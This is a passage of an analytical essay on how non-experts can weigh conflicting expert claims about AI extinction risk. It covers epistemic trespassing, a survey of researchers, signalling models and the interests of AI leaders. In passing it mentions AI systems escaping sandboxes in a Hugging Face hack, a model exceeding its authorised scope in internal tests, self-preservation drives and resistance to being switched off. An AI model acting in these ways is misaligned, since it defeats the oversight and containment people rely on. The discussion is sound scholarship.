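Goldman anticipated part of the objection to using arguments. Most premises in an expert's argument are what he calls esoteric, meaning a layperson can't tell whether they are true. So he suggested that listeners judge the exchange instead. If one speaker rebuts every point and the other never manages to, that is some sign that the first knows more. He admitted that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because coaching produces them too. Levy thinks the problem is worse, because a well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert every time unless the expert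 is also good at debating.

LeCun's argument that orangutans are clever without wanting to dominate is a fair test of whether Goldman or Levy is right. An attentive layperson can see after a few minutes' explanation that the argument doesn't answer Carlsmith, which supports Goldman. But whether anyone could build LeCun's hard-wired guardrails is an esoteric question, which the layperson again can't judge, as Levy predicts.

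Levy thinks everybody already uses the five sources, including people who end up believing nonsense. He doesn't tell people to ignore them, but he thinks they extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities and scientific academies comes to trust the people those institutions endorse, and the same happens with someone who trusts bad sources. This works well on climate change for anyone who already trusts the major scientific bodies, because those bodies agree. It works badly on AI danger because the institutions have honoured people on both sides. A reader who trusts the Turing Award, for example, has the same reason to trust Hinton, Bengio and LeCun.

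Goldman called his own conclusion mixed, and his proposal is still modestly useful after Levy's criticism. Readers can use the five sources to rule out some people, such as a commentator with no training, no record and an obvious product to sell. In some cases, track records are also more reliable than the other four sources. Goldman thought they might be the best source, because anybody can often check a prediction afterwards, even if only an expert could have made it. Levy agrees that this sometimes works, but adds that disputes don't usually last when the record is that easy to check.

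A layperson can also try to check whether a speaker's expertise matches the claim, which is easier than deciding who is right. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors can often tell from credentials and track record when a witness has strayed outside his field. Levy doubts that laypeople can do even this. He gives the case of William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans cause climate change. Happer looks like an outsider, but climate science employs many physicists, so knowing that he is a physicist doesn't settle whether he is an outsider. To match a speaker to a claim about AI danger, a listener similarly needs to know which fields bear on which claims.

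### Which field the question belongs to

Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it well takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The danger from AI is another hybridized question. The table maps six professions to the steps in Carlsmith's argument.

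| Field | What its members know best | Where that helps in the chain | What they often don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | How models learn, and what they can do | Whether people can build AI that plans and beats the best humans at important tasks | How companies, armies and governments will use it |
| Robotics | How long a laboratory machine takes to become reliable in the physical world | How fast AI could act without human hands | What software can achieve without a body |
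| AI safety research | How models acquire goals that nobody intended, and what they do when someone corrects them | Whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | How well institutions respond to accidents |
| Security | How intruders break into and out of systems, and how defenders contain them | Whether a misbehaving system could escape and do great damage | What future models will try to do |
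| Risk analysis | How failures spread, and what stops them | Whether damage could grow until nearly everyone has lost power | How AI models work inside |
| Forecasting | How to put a number on an uncertain event and check it later | Combining the links into one probability | The detail of any one link |

The table barely covers two of Carlsmith's premises. One is that there are strong incentives to build power-seeking systems, which is mainly a question for economists and political scientists. The other is that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, which is mainly a question for moral philosophers. Few of the best-known people in the public dispute come from these fields.

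The Hugging Face hack shows why it matters which field a claim belongs to. LeCun blames the sandboxes, which is a claim about security, so a specialist in containing hostile software could judge it better than most deep-learning researchers. People who study how training shapes a model's behaviour are better placed to judge whether later models will try harder to get out. Neither group has special knowledge of whether a frightening incident would lead Congress to act, although the fourth and fifth premises depend heavily on how people respond to warnings.

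### Epistemic trespassing

Ballantyne defines an epistemic trespasser as someone with expertise in one field who passes judgment in another where they lack it. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons, and then claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effect, Pauling accused them of fraud.

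Ballantyne objects to people holding confident answers to questions outside their field, not to their looking into those questions. A trespasser who notices that relevant evidence or skills lie in another field has a reason to be less confident, unless the other field has nothing relevant to offer, the trespasser's own evidence is conclusive, or the trespasser's skills transfer. Ballantyne thinks each of these defences applies much less often than trespassers suppose.

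He expects skill transfer to be among the most common excuses, and skills do sometimes transfer. In a 1941 repetition of a 1908 experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at a target under water. Some had first learned how light bends at the surface, which makes the target appear to be where it isn't. When the experimenters changed the depth, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it, because the principle they had learned still applied. But a trespasser whose skills transfer still has to learn the other field's evidence.

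Brooks's career in robotics is good preparation for judging how far an impressive demonstration is from a dependable product. It is less clear that this experience applies to language models, because a developer can give a new model to all its users in a day, while somebody has to manufacture, ship and repair every robot. So Brooks has unusual authority when he says that machines will be slow to take over physical work. When he predicts the pace of change in software, listeners should ask what he has learned from people who train language models. His more general claim, that people will see an existential threat coming in time to react, falls outside robotics.

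Hinton and LeCun won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, so they are well within their field when Hinton says that nobody properly understands these systems and LeCun says that language models lack an internal model of the world. But Hinton also suggests that a "Chernobyl" might bring world leaders to their senses, and LeCun expects big companies to capture their regulators. These are claims about politics, and the award is not evidence of expertise in that subject. A listener who discounts Hinton's extinction figure because it depends on political judgements should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason.

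Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who studies the equations that describe black holes, disputes both the fear of extinction and the idea that AI will soon replace mathematicians. In his October 2026 essay, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he argues that today's self-improving systems work within frameworks that people designed, and that there is no evidence yet of a self-sustaining process. He compares the problem to creating life from simple chemicals. Biologists have made many of the components in seventy years of trying, but have not got them to sustain one another. He also asks what objective a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or quantum mechanics, when those discoveries changed the framework itself.

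Klainerman is well qualified to assess what AI has done in mathematics. OpenAI announced in September that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Few people are better placed to judge this result than Klainerman, who calls it technically impressive but says it teaches little about real fluids, since the solutions are highly unphysical and probably very unstable. He also points out that Abel's proof about fifth-degree equations settled one question, while Galois's later theory explained the answer and transformed algebra. A machine that produces proofs like Abel's might still be far from inventing theories like Galois's.

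A mathematician's skill at spotting a gap between premises and conclusion surely transfers, and it supports his narrower point that recent results don't prove a runaway process is coming. It gives less support to his forecast that people will go on supplying the new ideas in AI research "for the foreseeable future", which depends on evidence about AI research. His examples of self-improvement are AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and two systems from 2025. He doesn't address Amodei's claim, made a month earlier, that AI was already speeding up its own development. His other arguments draw on biochemistry and the philosophy of mind, including his belief that reality extends beyond the physical world. Carlsmith's first premise also doesn't require a machine that could have invented calculus.

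Klainerman himself complains about misused authority. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, one of the highest honours in mathematics, used his prize lecture to predict that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman calls that "irresponsible", partly because a new medallist said it with full confidence. Yet Tsimerman was talking about his own subject, at least in part, and Klainerman's dismissal of extinction takes him further from home. (Klainerman ends by recommending that people build powerful tools and give up trying to build machines that surpass them in everything. Some of the people he criticises would gladly accept that.)

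Trespassing gives these people, and anyone relying on them, a reason to be less sure, but it doesn't make them wrong. Disqualifying every trespasser would leave almost nobody, because a safety researcher who gives a p(doom) is also guessing about economics and politics. Ballantyne suggests that experts either learn the other field or confine themselves to narrower questions. They can also speak conditionally, by saying what follows from their own field if another field supports some claim. Carlsmith's chain suits this approach, because a machine-learning researcher can estimate how likely a certain kind of training is to produce unintended goals, and leave it to others to say whether companies will use it.

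### What 111 researchers knew about the arguments

If judging AI danger requires knowledge of several fields, many AI researchers may know little about the parts outside their own. Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge, tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about a hundred doctoral students, about twenty LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from his own fellowship programme. About 10% replied, giving him 111 respondents. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

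Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms and how much they agreed with nine statements. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The opposing "AI as uncontrollable agent" view is that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

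Individual respondents don't divide as neatly as these patterns in the answers. In Field's results, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned (his abstract gives 78%), and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, although Field assigns the statements to opposite views. Someone can consistently think that the risk is exaggerated and that researchers should still worry about it, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the 77% expect a catastrophe.

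One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Carlsmith's argument relies on this idea, so anyone assessing the argument needs to understand it, even if they don't know the name. Field's abstract reports that only 21% "had heard of" it, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. A third had never heard of the alignment problem itself or had only heard of it.

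People less familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But most of the relationships were weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Familiarity with the concept therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (−0.23 squared is 0.05).

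### Ignorance or selection

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That would explain the off-switch result, because the statement sounds obviously true until someone explains why a system might try to prevent being switched off. It would also mean that many machine-learning researchers' lack of worry is only weak evidence that AI is safe, because they would never have examined the part of the argument that worries others.

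Some of Field's own results fit this explanation badly. Half of the respondents (51%) agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, although most of them barely knew the technical term for this, so people can accept the idea without knowing the vocabulary. Field also gave each person one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, including a passage by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was an ordinary news article used as a comparison. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause, the warnings should have had a larger effect, though the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text. Ignorance is an even poorer explanation of LeCun's position, because he has argued about these ideas in public for years.

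The other possibility is that concern comes before knowledge. People who already worry about AI have a reason to learn the vocabulary and perhaps make a career of it, while people who read one article and find it silly have little reason to continue. Field's safety researchers came mostly from a fellowship that attracts people with this interest. There were probably only seven of them, since all nine averages he reports for the group are multiples of one seventh. On rough assumptions, seven people who were this worried and knew the term well could alone produce most of a correlation of −0.23. Field doesn't report the correlation without them, but he does warn that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

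Selection would also affect the estimates that safety researchers give. Klainerman's notes collect several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who thought the chance was one in ten thousand would be less likely to spend a career on it, so estimates like these would be high even if the evidence were weak. They could still be right, since some people presumably entered the field because they noticed a real problem early.

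Knowing a field's terms doesn't show that its claims are true. Ballantyne dismisses astrology even though he admits that astrologers have skills and evidence he lacks. But he warns that it is easier for outsiders to call a field worthless than to be right about it, and that they usually have to study its work first. A sceptic who has never looked at the case for instrumental convergence isn't yet entitled to dismiss AI safety research in the same way. Worried people have gaps in their knowledge too, since the most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

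Both explanations could be partly true, and Field's data can't separate them because he measured knowledge and concern at the same time. A better study would record how worried researchers are before they encounter the arguments, then follow them for some years, including those who lose interest. Another would give a proper course on AI safety to randomly chosen machine-learning researchers and compare them with colleagues who didn't take it. If the course made them much more worried, that would support Field's explanation. If they learned the terms but stayed calm, the link between knowledge and worry would look more like selection.

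## How interests affect what leaders say

Goldman advised laypeople to consider an expert's interests, and Levy objected that each side accuses the other and outsiders can't weigh the accusations. The AI dispute fits his description. LeCun says Amodei exaggerates the danger to stay in control, Huang says the people giving warnings have "ulterior reasons", and Huang himself has made a fortune from AI chips. An outsider can still make some progress by asking how much less weight to give each statement because of the speaker's interests.

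### How much a statement reveals

A statement is evidence of what a speaker believes only so far as they would have said something else if they had believed otherwise. A dealer who calls every car reliable tells a buyer nothing by calling this one reliable. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the chance that the speaker would make the statement if they privately saw a high risk, divided by the chance that they would make it if they didn't. A listener multiplies it by the odds they gave beforehand:

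posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener starts with even odds (1 to 1) that a speaker privately sees a high risk. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| What the speaker does | Chance if they see high risk | Chance if they don't | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability that they see high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a warning that costs nothing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
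| Gives a warning at a heavy cost to themselves | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Reassures people, and profits from calm | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2/3 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

A warning that goes against the speaker's interests is the most informative statement, because hardly anyone who wasn't worried would give it, even though most worried people wouldn't either. A reassurance changes the listener's view little when the listener already expected it from that speaker. Suppose the same speaker could only reassure or warn, and the chance of a warning was 0.4 if the speaker was worried and 0.1 if not. For a listener who started at even odds, a warning would raise the odds that the speaker was worried to 4 to 1, or 80%.

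The absence of a costly warning is weak evidence that someone isn't worried. On the table's figures, 70% of worried people and 97% of unworried people would not give one, so its absence only lowers the probability that a person is worried from 50% to 42%. A researcher who stays in a well-paid job may therefore still be quite worried.

Nobody knows the true figures for Amodei or Huang, but the formula helps clarify what their critics are claiming. When LeCun says that Amodei warns people for commercial reasons, he means that Amodei would have given the same warnings if he had thought AI was safe. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the warnings would not be evidence of what Amodei believes.

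### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call talk cheap when nobody can verify it and lying does not directly harm the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this usage to work of the early 1980s. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much cheap talk can convey. In the model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

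Suppose the true risk is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the speaker always wants the public to react as if it were 10 points higher. If he gave exact figures, he would add 10 to each. The public would learn to subtract 10, he would add more, and the figures would become meaningless.

He can still use two words honestly. Suppose he says "low" for risks below 30 and "high" for the rest, and the public reacts as if the risk were in the middle of the range he names, 15 or 65. At a true risk of 30 he wants a reaction of 40, which is equally far from both, so he doesn't care which word he uses. Below 30 he prefers the reaction to "low", and above 30 the reaction to "high". But if he wanted reactions 25 points too strong, the dividing line would fall to zero, and the public would learn nothing from his answer because he would always say "high".

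It is unwise to read much into whether a speaker with something to gain puts the risk at 10% or 20%. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes describe two extremes, in which a speaker who wants exactly what the listener wants can convey everything they know, and one who wants the exact opposite cannot convey anything. AI leaders fall somewhere in between. Amodei and Huang would both die in an extinction, so they share the public's interest in avoiding one, but they would also gain far more than most people if a gamble on fast progress succeeded.

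*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how an action can be persuasive when talk isn't. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but if less productive people find education harder, a degree can be a sign of productivity even if the course taught nothing useful. The signal works only if it is easier for some kinds of people to send than for others, as Macmillan's textbook chapter *16.4 Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* explains. A sacrifice is therefore good evidence of fear about AI only if someone without that fear would have been much less willing to make it.

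### What companies can gain from warnings

When a company warns that its product is powerful, it also advertises the product. Anthropic reportedly withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and LeCun dismissed the episode as "BS from self-delusion", according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*. The same article quotes a leaked memo, attributed to OpenAI's chief revenue officer, that described Anthropic's message as "built on fear" and on the belief that only a few elites should be in charge of AI. She also had an interest in criticizing Anthropic, since her job is to win customers from it.

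Warnings may also help a company raise money. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible share offering, and that xAI had raised $20 billion. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto noted that some readers took Amodei's September essay for "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", but decided to take it at face value. Investors like to hear that a product is powerful, but they are less likely to enjoy hearing that its maker wants to slow down, so this motive explains the warnings better than it explains the proposal to slow down.

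The most serious accusation is that some AI companies stoke fear to win rules that would hurt their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to closed models, which run on computers they control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer for access. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that closed-model companies would benefit from more scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Anthropic had published a report on a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator had called for tougher rules, when LeCun made a similar charge against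 the company.

Warnings can also be bad for business. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and some technologists blamed the company's own warnings, as Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported. The Financial Times had found that Anthropic and Amodei used 5 words about risk, regulation or restrictions per 1,000 words in their public statements that year, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman.

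Harm from speaking out is evidence of a speaker's sincerity only if the speaker expected it, and Anthropic may not have expected the ban. But Amodei knew about the ban by September, when he published a stronger warning. The word count suggests that Altman rarely gave warnings, so his September warning is more informative than it would have been from someone who gave one every week, although such warnings were popular by then.

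### LeCun's charge against Amodei

LeCun put his accusation most bluntly in a post on X on 22 November 2026, writing that Amodei's "spiel since GPT-2" (a 2019 OpenAI model) had been to hype the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". He added that Amodei left OpenAI because he wasn't going to have control there. LeCun compared all this to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing in Arabic script. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* quotes the post and notes that historians dispute parts of the Ottoman story.

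Amodei had answered the main point in July, in an Anthropic statement on open-weight models. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban" on them and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He conceded that a ban on their use by American businesses would protect US companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He wanted the government to keep powerful chips from China, deter large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

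This answers the accusation that Amodei wants open models made illegal, at least on the public record. At a 2023 Senate hearing that LeCun cites against him, Amodei also said that open-source AI was beneficial in most scientific fields and that the risks from the open models of the time were relatively limited. A milder accusation still stands, which is that compulsory tests would probably benefit his company, even if he sincerely wants them for safety. People can strip the safeguards from an open model, and the developer can't recall it, so the tests would probably stop more of the strongest open models than closed ones.

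His behaviour towards the rest of the industry is harder to interpret. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier developer that refused to sign an open letter, led by Huang, asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models but signed it, so Anthropic's business model alone can't explain its refusal.

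The dates also count against LeCun's explanation. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he had begun working on AI's risks by 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. A wish to protect Anthropic can't be why he started, but it could still influence how strongly he states the risks now and which remedies he prefers.

LeCun's accusations aren't entirely consistent, either. While still at Meta, he called Amodei "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" for warning about AGI while working on it, or else the victim of a "huge superiority complex", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. He also called Amodei "deluded" about the dangers. A deluded person's warnings are sincere, so they show what he believes, which a dishonest person's warnings don't. Delusion and dishonesty are therefore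 different reasons for ignoring Amodei, and they need different evidence.

LeCun has interests too. He used to work at Meta, which released open-weight models, so strict rules on such models would have hurt his employer. He now runs a company trying to build an alternative to large language models, so he benefits if investors believe that those models are a dead end. But he was dismissing existential risk long before he founded that company.

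### Huang's charge, and the interest in calm

Huang made his accusation in an interview with CBS, quoted by Hong. He said that hearing claims about the end of the world from the people making them "makes no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He then admitted that he didn't know what the motives were. According to a headline in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026), he called the worries "made up".

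This is a weak argument. Huang finds the belief so unreasonable that he concludes nobody really holds it, but people often sincerely hold beliefs that others find absurd. He would need evidence that the people who profess it say something different in private.

Huang also made a more specific accusation, which can be checked against proposals from the people giving warnings: that they want "to be relieved of the laws we do have". In his November essay, Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability and says that companies complying with a new AI law should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with it. Amodei wrote the essay two months after Huang's interview and may have been responding to such criticism, but his position is still the opposite of what Huang accused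 him of wanting.

Nvidia has a large financial interest in people staying calm about AI. Its revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, including $89 billion from data centres, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). If developers trained new models more slowly, they might buy fewer chips. Nvidia also wants to sell more in China, where the US government still bars it from selling its most advanced chips. Amodei wants to keep powerful chips out of China altogether, so he and Huang have a direct commercial conflict as well as a disagreement about extinction. Open-weight models probably help Nvidia too, because companies that run their own models need chips.

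In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, the interviewer asked Huang why Americans should trust him given these incentives. He replied that Nvidia's success is "directly connected to the safe deployment of products and services". That is a fair answer for accidents that scare off customers, but it doesn't cover a risk that no one can see until after the sale. Anthropic, or any other company Huang suspects of ulterior motives, could give the same answer.

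Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, so he no longer has to defend the company's sales. If he keeps saying the same things, they deserve a little more weight. But he probably still cares about Nvidia's share price.

Zuckerberg's reassurance also serves his company, since he wants each developer to manage safety under existing law. Wang's warning is more surprising because he works for Zuckerberg, so it should count for more than the same warning from someone at Anthropic. But a company trying to catch up with its rivals also gains when its AI chief announces that superintelligence is arriving.

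### Academics, campaigners and sceptics

People without a company to promote have interests too. An academic who studies loss of control over AI is more likely to get grants and students if the problem looks urgent. Another who studies biased hiring software competes for the same money and attention. Campaign groups need donors, who give more when they are alarmed. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and their institute exists because of the danger they describe.

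Professional sceptics also have an audience that wants to hear that the latest breakthrough is overrated. Someone who has spent ten years calling the danger imaginary, or ten years predicting disaster, would find it embarrassing to change their mind. Concern for reputation may bias a scientist as much as owning shares would, and no financial disclosure would reveal it.

LeCun thinks vanity is part of the explanation. In a dispute about jobs, he said that people like Amodei are "deluded or biased by their vested interests in magnifying the impact of their work", according to Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’*. The same bias could affect Hinton, because warning that his invention might end the world also implies that it is important. It could equally affect LeCun's claims for his own new architecture. To his credit, LeCun told readers in the same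 exchange not to listen to him about jobs either, and to ask economists.

### Departures and pauses

Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is the best-known sacrifice by someone worried about AI. He was 75, an age when many people have already retired, so he probably gave up less than Coxon, a younger researcher, did by resigning. His departure is more useful as evidence about his later warnings. They could no longer help sell his employer's products, and his employer could no longer restrain him, so the commercial explanations for Amodei's warnings don't apply to Hinton's.

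The pauses by AI companies in 2026 look more expensive. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused most other work with its most capable models, then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

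But a company that didn't fear a catastrophe might have done the same. After the Hugging Face hack, any developer had reason to fear lawsuits and lost customers. Meta also delayed its Muse models over safety and security, as Mint reported, and Zuckerberg called the delay "clearly the right thing for people and for us". Even Huang tells companies to stop and "make sure you get it right" if a product seems out of control. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a company would pause with probability 0.9 if its leaders feared catastrophe and 0.6 if they only feared another embarrassing hack. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a pause would raise a 50% probability that the leaders feared catastrophe to only 60%.

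The pauses are much better evidence that the companies had trouble controlling their current models than they are evidence about catastrophe. LeCun can accept that the companies had this trouble without changing his mind, because he blames it on bad engineering. A company would send a clearer signal about catastrophe if it paused without an incident forcing it to, and stayed paused while its rivals caught up.

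Calling for a collective slowdown is weaker evidence of concern about danger than it seems, because a leading company loses little if everyone slows down together, and may even secure its lead. Amodei himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cynical company could therefore propose the same plan, though this doesn't make the plan a bad one.

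Anthropic took a bigger risk when it promised to admit outside evaluators, because it made the promise alone and the evaluators might find something embarrassing. Mowshowitz praises the promise but says it has not been fully kept. The companies have given evaluators some access, but less than an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. If evaluators get proper access, the public will rely less on guessing whether anyone is sincere, because someone outside the company will have seen the evidence.

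### Why people who warn keep building

Amodei, Altman and Musk all warn about AI while competing to build more powerful models. LeCun thinks only dishonesty or arrogance can explain doing both.

Amodei offers another explanation, arguing that if his company didn't build advanced AI, the world would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would build it first. He also thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers work, and that the right choices could make it "very small". He wants Anthropic to start what he calls a race to the top, in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it.

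If he believes all this, he can think the danger is serious and still build, so continued building is only moderate evidence against his sincerity. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of developers who saw a high risk would carry on because of the race argument, compared with 95% of those who didn't see one. If we had put the chance that he sees a high risk at 50%, learning that he kept building would lower it to about 42%. LeCun's argument works only if almost no developers who saw a high risk would carry on.

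The race argument also conveniently recommends what an ambitious company would want to do anyway. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz objects that this weakens the case for being first.

One way to test the argument is to look for occasions when safety and profit conflicted. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that it isn't always clear whether it had a choice. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would realise this. The promise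 would bind Anthropic far more if it named in advance a specific test result that would make it stop.

### A motive does not make a claim false

Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, suggest that some people should believe both that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool the public and that AI may still kill everyone. These beliefs are compatible, and rejecting a claim because of why someone made it is a mistake called the genetic fallacy. It would be just as wrong to reject Huang's claim because he sells chips.

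Even perfect knowledge of a speaker's beliefs would settle less than people expect. Suppose that AI leaders are only modestly good judges of the danger, so that each has a 60% chance of privately seeing a high risk if the risk really is high, and a 40% chance if it isn't. A listener who starts at 50% and somehow learns for certain that a leader is worried should move to 60%. Someone who hears the costly warning from the earlier table should move almost as far, to 58%:

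- chance of the warning if the risk is high: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.192
- chance of the warning if it isn't: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.138
- 0.192 ÷ (0.192 + 0.138) = 58%

The free warning would move the same listener to 53%. On these invented figures, the leaders' poor judgement limits what a listener can learn far more than any dishonesty does.

Readers can often avoid the question of motive by finding the same claim in a source with different interests. Amodei profits if people distrust open-weight models. But the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led with more than 100 experts, also found that users can remove such models' safeguards more easily and that nobody can recall the models after release, according to NDTV. It found that the models help research and competition as well. Bengio is worried about AI and may have biases of his own, but he doesn't depend on sales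 of Claude.

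## Whether leaders say in public what they think in private

Huang could support his charge of ulterior motives by showing that the people who warn about AI are less worried in private. Some of their employees say these leaders are more frightened than they sound in public. To check either claim, an outsider needs to know what leaders said or did when they weren't addressing the public. Colleagues' accounts, court files, lobbying and employment contracts each provide partial evidence.

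A leader might hide how dangerous he thinks AI is, or how carelessly his company handles it. People can easily confuse the two because whistleblowers often allege both.

### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), he wrote in his resignation thread that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private.

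This claim is mostly about tone. An executive who tells a reporter that the risks are serious and tells a colleague that he is scared may have the same probability in mind both times. Coxon's thread named no executive and gave no figures, so nobody can compare a particular private remark with a particular interview.

He also described his two employers differently. Caras y Caretas' *Investigador de Anthropic renunció porque la IA "podría matarnos a todos"* reports him as saying that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were caught in a race to be first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, most of the hidden fear is at Anthropic, because many people at OpenAI are less afraid.

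Coxon worked at both companies and gave up a good job to speak. He didn't work in safety research, so he is less likely than a safety researcher to have joined because he was already worried. But employees see less than outsiders tend to assume. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* points out that AI companies compartmentalize some information, and that staff have to wait for news of competitors like everyone else. Coxon also wants a slowdown, and his account of what executives really think helps that cause. He told the BBC that without a slowdown soon there was "a strong chance" of humanity ending in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

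Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied within hours. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He also said that current models pose a low risk, and that he was worried about a superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than expected.

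Coverage of his estimate was imprecise and could make the risk seem either smaller or more imminent than he had said. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, called it a "nonzero chance", which would also describe a chance of one in a million. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gave the period as "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to about four.

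Hubinger's post supports Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe, but it weakens his claim that they hide it. Hubinger, a senior employee, gave an alarming number under his own name while still working there. Several others then spoke publicly. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but he called the pace "frankly terrifying".

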